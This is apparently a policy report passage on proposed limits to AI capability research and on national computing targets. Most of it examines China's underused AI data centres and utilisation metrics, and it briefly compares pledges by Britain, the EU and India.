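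Even so, Fist, Khan and colleagues write in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, their summary of the report, that they are not certain the benefits of slowing AI outweigh the downsides. They worry that governments would regulate badly, and want to avoid creating an apparatus that someone could misuse, for example to concentrate power in a few companies. The AI Futures Project has the same worry about risk limits, but thinks compute floors are much less open to abuse.

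### Opponents of any floor

Some critics reject the purpose of a floor altogether. According to Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*, people who want AI to advance faster dismissed the belief behind the group's earlier plan for a US-China pause, that superintelligent AI will inevitably destroy humanity. One reader of the AI Futures Project's blog called for deregulation instead, and another argued that officials would use an emergency to gain power. A floor does not require certainty of disaster, but it would delay better medicines and other benefits of capability research, which is a real loss if the danger turns out to be small.

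The most common objection is that China would take the lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six or seven months behind, or 13 or 14 if they could not follow American work so closely. Slower American progress would give them less to copy. Each advance also takes several times as much compute as the last, so giving up a large share of compute sets a developer back less than it seems to. The article concludes that limits on compute would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. This forecast would be less reassuring if the limits lasted several years.

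A slowdown could also end in a sudden acceleration. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that under the proposed US-China pause, the two countries would build up huge amounts of compute, which would make an intelligence explosion much faster if the deal collapsed. Floors in one country carry a smaller version of this risk. Suppose a company's compute grows from 100 to 400 units while the law limits capability research to 5%, or 20 units. If Congress repealed the law and the company went back to 64%, capability research would jump to 256 units at once.

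Congress would first have to pass the law. The AI Futures Project thinks the government could require companies to slow down today with essentially no preparation. A reader of its blog replied that no existing statute mentions compute allocation, and that a new law and the rules under it would take four to six years. Another reader answered that Congress has passed emergency laws within days. Both can be right, since Congress might pass a law quickly after a disaster but still lack auditors who know how to enforce it.

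The November 2026 elections improved the prospects for a law, but not by enough. Wiblin reports in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that four in five Americans want to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. But President Trump opposes any binding regulation of AI, and Wiblin thinks Congress would struggle to find the 67 senators and 290 representatives needed to override his veto without weakening the rules until they achieved little. Until a law passes, floors would depend on the companies' consent, and a company could end the auditors' access as soon as their findings threatened a training run.

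## National targets for computing capacity

Governments often state their AI goals in chips, computing speed or money invested. These are easy to count but don't show whether anyone uses the machines. In the best-documented case, China passed its main computing target by a wide margin, but since 2024 its own officials and press have complained about new data centres that stand half empty.

### China's target for 2025

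In October 2023 six Chinese government bodies promised to raise the country's computing power above 300 EFLOPS by 2025. It was 197 EFLOPS that August, according to Xinhua's *China unveils action plan for computing power infrastructure development* (2023). One EFLOPS is a quintillion (10^18) calculations per second, roughly the combined speed of two million ordinary laptops.

The *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023), issued by China's industry ministry (MIIT) and other ministries, sets yearly goals for eight indicators. By 2025 China was to have 50 AI computing centres, and AI computing was to make up 35% of total computing capacity. The other indicators cover networks and storage, and none of the eight measures how much of the capacity is used. The ministries knew that capacity might go unused, because they told officials to monitor how full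 data centres were and to scrutinise new projects in areas where less than 50% was in use, but they set no national goal for utilisation.

Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* reports an official figure of 1,590 EFLOPS for AI computing alone by the end of 2025, about 15 times the 105 EFLOPS implied by 35% of 300. The comparison is shaky because a chip can do far more calculations per second at low numerical precision than at high precision, and Data Center Dynamics noted that the government had not disclosed how it measured the 2023 figure. *Tech war* (Che, 2024) reported an official total of 246 EFLOPS for all kinds of computing in June 2024, so a rise to 1,590 for AI alone in 18 months probably reflects a change in counting as well as new machines.

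Builders also exceeded the goal of 50 AI centres. China had more than 500 in use by June 2026 and nearly 400 more planned or under construction, according to Huxiu's *全国500座智算中心* (2026). Even if this count uses a broader definition, the target clearly did not limit how many were built.

### How much stands idle

Several estimates suggest that AI computing centres in China do about a third of the work they could, or less.

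| Who made the estimate | When | Share in use | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four sources who spoke to Reuters | Mid-2025 | 20% to 30% | Not stated |
| CAICT, a state research academy | 2025 | 36.8% | Chip-hours used, out of those available |
| Inspur, a server maker | 2026 | About 30% | Average use of AI centres |
| A manager at Tencent Cloud | Mid-2026 | Under 30% | Rated speed turned into work |

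The Reuters figure appeared in Malay Mail (2025), and the others come from Huxiu's September article and one it published in July 2026. CAICT's percentage represents 1.4 billion hours of chip time used out of 3.8 billion.

A more dramatic claim, that up to 80% of China's new computing resources were unused, came from Chinese news outlets and spread through AIwire's *China’s Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025), among others. The Chinese news site Guancha (2026) objected to a similar figure from JPMorgan because it lumped AI centres together with ordinary data centres. Guancha also listed five things that people in the industry mean by utilisation:

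- how many racks hold equipment
- how much of that equipment is switched on
- how hard the chips work
- how much of their work advances the training of a model
- how much of the capacity earns money

The estimates in the table therefore support one another less than they seem to, since CAICT counted hours and Tencent's manager counted work.

Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) tracked more than 1,000 Chinese data centres for *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* and dismissed the idea that "China is empty" as a lazy assumption. They sell this data, so they have an interest in showing that others are wrong. But they too found high vacancy, as well as a shortage of capacity suitable for AI.

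### Peak speed and useful work

Zhang Jin, the Tencent manager, explained the 30% as the product of two figures. Chips in Chinese AI centres run at about 60% of their rated speed when they are working, and they carry about half of the load they could (0.6 × 0.5 = 30%).

Huxiu's July article was too harsh in concluding that 70 of every 100 yuan spent on computing went to waste. A centre that was busy all year at the same efficiency would still score only 60%, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. Better engineering can recover some, but not all, of the other 40 points. The article also reports that the leading platforms achieve 90% to 95% utilisation, which must be a different measure, probably the share of chips that customers have rented.

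Suppose a city buys 10,000 chips, each rated at a thousandth of an EFLOPS, and announces a 10-EFLOPS centre. Together, the chips could run for 87.6 million hours a year. If the centre installs 80% of them, customers rent half of the available time and the software runs at 60% of the rated speed, the city gets the equivalent of 21 million hours at full speed. The table compares this with two ways of spending more money on the centre.

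| | Announced capacity | Chip-hours rented | Useful work, in full-speed hours | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original centre | 10 EFLOPS | 35 million | 21 million | 24% |
| Twice the chips, same customers | 20 EFLOPS | 35 million | 21 million | 12% |
| Same chips, software at 75% | 10 EFLOPS | 35 million | 26 million | 30% |

Buying more chips doubles the figure that counts towards a national target, even though it adds no useful work. Hiring engineers to improve the software adds a quarter more work but doesn't change the official figure.

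Chips also differ in output, which a count of installed chips would not reflect. Servers with Huawei's 910B and 910C chips produce between a sixth and a third as much AI text per day as servers with Nvidia's H800, according to Goldman Sachs research cited in UDN's *陸資料中心容量世界第二 字節占比超過20%成最大租戶*.

### Why local governments kept building

The national target probably caused little of the overbuilding directly, since officials who wanted only to reach 50 centres could have stopped long ago. The pressure seems to have been local. Huxiu's September article reports that local officials are assessed on money invested, racks installed and total computing speed. The companies that might rent the machines care about chip-hours, occupancy and the cost of running an AI model. Holmström and Milgrom's model roughly fits this case, with construction as the measured task and finding customers as the neglected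 one.

An employee of a Chinese chip start-up told Che that provincial governments backed data centres to boost the local economy and gave little thought to running them afterwards. Shan Zhiguang, a director at a government research centre, warned in April 2024 that many places were building to suit suppliers' sales plans. In November 2026, *Study Times*, the newspaper of the Communist Party's main training school, said local governments were grabbing land and resources as an "entry ticket" to the industry and buying chips blindly, according to the Hong Kong news service etnet.

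Some regions also wanted to use their surplus renewable power. The largest clusters of data centres are in Inner Mongolia and Ningxia, which Carnegie Endowment (2026) counts among the regions that waste the most renewable power because they cannot use or export it. A data centre could use that surplus only if it had customers.

Demand also changed after many projects had begun, and private investors misjudged this as badly as officials did. Of the 144 companies that registered to develop large language models in 2024, only about 10% were still investing in large-scale training by the time Sixth Tone reported on the empty centres. Most of the rest were adapting existing models, typically those of the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

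Beijing's industrial policy made the mismatch worse. Many government-backed centres had tacit orders to favour Chinese chips, which are harder to combine into large clusters and work with fewer models. *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* (Liang, 2026) attributes the idle capacity to incompatible software, poor scheduling and weak coordination between buyers and sellers. Any of these can leave a centre idle while companies elsewhere are short of computing power.

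### What Beijing did next

In early 2025 the state planning agency began a nationwide review. It tightened checks on projects planned after 20 March and banned local governments from taking part in small ones. One person familiar with the review told Reuters that the agency wanted evidence of a purchase agreement and a minimum rate of use for new projects. Local governments had already cancelled more than 100 projects in 18 months, compared with 11 in 2023.

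A minimum rate of use is a better test than capacity, but local officials could game it too. They could ask a state-owned company to contract for computing time it doesn't need, or a centre could fill its machines with pointless jobs. A project manager quoted by Malay Mail said investors were already building centres because they expected government bodies and state firms to buy the capacity. Payments from customers with no ties to the local government would be harder to fake.

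The government also plans to link the centres into a national network by 2028, so that a centre in the west can sell spare computing time to a company on the coast. According to Huxiu's July article, about 70% of AI computing capacity is already connected. But the official report for 2025 lists only 110 EFLOPS, about 7% of the AI total, as available for the national trial platform to schedule. The two figures may describe different systems, but a distant customer can't necessarily use a machine just because it is connected to a network. Centres with different chips are difficult to run as one service, and many western sites respond too slowly for uses such as high-frequency trading.

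These measures have not ended the competition. In July 2026, *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) described a nationwide scramble in which towns and counties were winning data centres from some major cities. The same month, *MIIT rumored to rein in local data center builds* (Trivium China, 2026) reported rumours of new limits on what local governments could build.

Then in September the industry ministry set another capacity target, 9,800 EFLOPS of AI computing by 2030. The Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao (2026) reports that the ministry wants to build infrastructure "moderately ahead" of need. The new target is more than six times the 2025 level, but it may not require anyone to do much more than they already intend. IDC, a research firm, and Inspur forecast a total of 10,524 EFLOPS in 2030 (Global Times, *China's intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*). The forecasters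 count capacity somewhat differently and presumably allow for government support, so it is unclear how much capacity the target will add.

### The case for building early

Defenders of the boom argue that companies can't develop AI services until the computing capacity exists, so low use at first is normal. Goldman Sachs says China is in a "build it and they will come" phase. According to official figures, China's daily use of tokens, the small units of text that AI models process, rose from about 100 billion in early 2024 to more than 140 trillion in March 2026.

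The low utilisation rates are less damning when capacity is growing this fast, because the amount in use can grow quickly even if the percentage stays the same. *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) reports that AI computing capacity rose by 177% in the year to June 2026. If about 30% of it was in use at both dates, the amount in use also rose by 177%, nearly tripling.

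But the new work may not be going to the empty centres. Alibaba's chief executive says almost no chips in its cloud are idle, while Huxiu describes a western AI park that filled less than 20% of a new hall built for 100,000 Chinese chips. If low use were just an early phase, centres finished in 2023 and 2024 should be filling up by now, but a national average can't show whether they are.

Railways are also a poor comparison for computing centres, because a railway can still be useful if passengers take years to arrive. Huxiu's July article warns that AI equipment may soon lose its value within two years of purchase. If a centre buys chips for 100 million yuan and leaves them idle for the first year, it wastes 25 million yuan if the chips stay useful for four years, and 50 million if they stay useful for only two.

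Everlyn and colleagues report that Chinese developers routinely finish a 100-megawatt data centre in under 12 months, which also weakens the argument for building far ahead of demand. A government could prepare the site and power supply early, since these keep their value, and buy the chips once customers have signed. Good chips are scarce in China, so a buyer who waits may not get any, but many of the idle centres hold chips that few customers want. The 2030 plan partly follows this approach by calling for centres that run finished models to be built according to need. At a conference in November 2026, Zheng Zheng of a Shanghai network company proposed judging a centre by the number of days between a contract and the first stable job, according to Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say*.

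### Britain, the EU and India

Other governments have made public computing pledges in different units.

| | Pledge | Progress by the end of 2025 | Intended users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | At least 20 times as much public AI research compute by 2030 | Isambard-AI, a large machine in Bristol, opened in July 2025 | Academics, start-ups and government researchers |
| EU | €20 billion for up to five "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips | 76 expressions of interest | Companies and researchers training large models |
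| India | At least 10,000 AI chips | Providers had offered more than 38,000 | Start-ups, researchers and public bodies |

Britain's pledge to multiply its computing capacity by 20 is less expensive than it sounds. If the price of computing halves every two years, that capacity will cost only about 3.5 times as much after five years. The pledge covers machines, but researchers also need engineers who can run jobs across thousands of chips. In 2023 Britain made some provision for safety research by promising its AI safety institute priority access to the new machines. But a new government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects in 2024, then revived the largest of them a year later.

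The 76 expressions of interest the EU received were offers to build, so they added no computing capacity. The EU's pledge also sets the number of chips per site but no target for how much they should be used.

India's approach deals best with idle capacity. Private providers supply most of the chips, and the government pays part of the hourly price when an approved user rents one, so an idle chip costs the public little. The programme also has separate budgets for training people, preparing data and research on safe AI. But the figure of 38,000 chips counts only what providers have offered, and the hours users rent would be a better measure of what the programme achieves.
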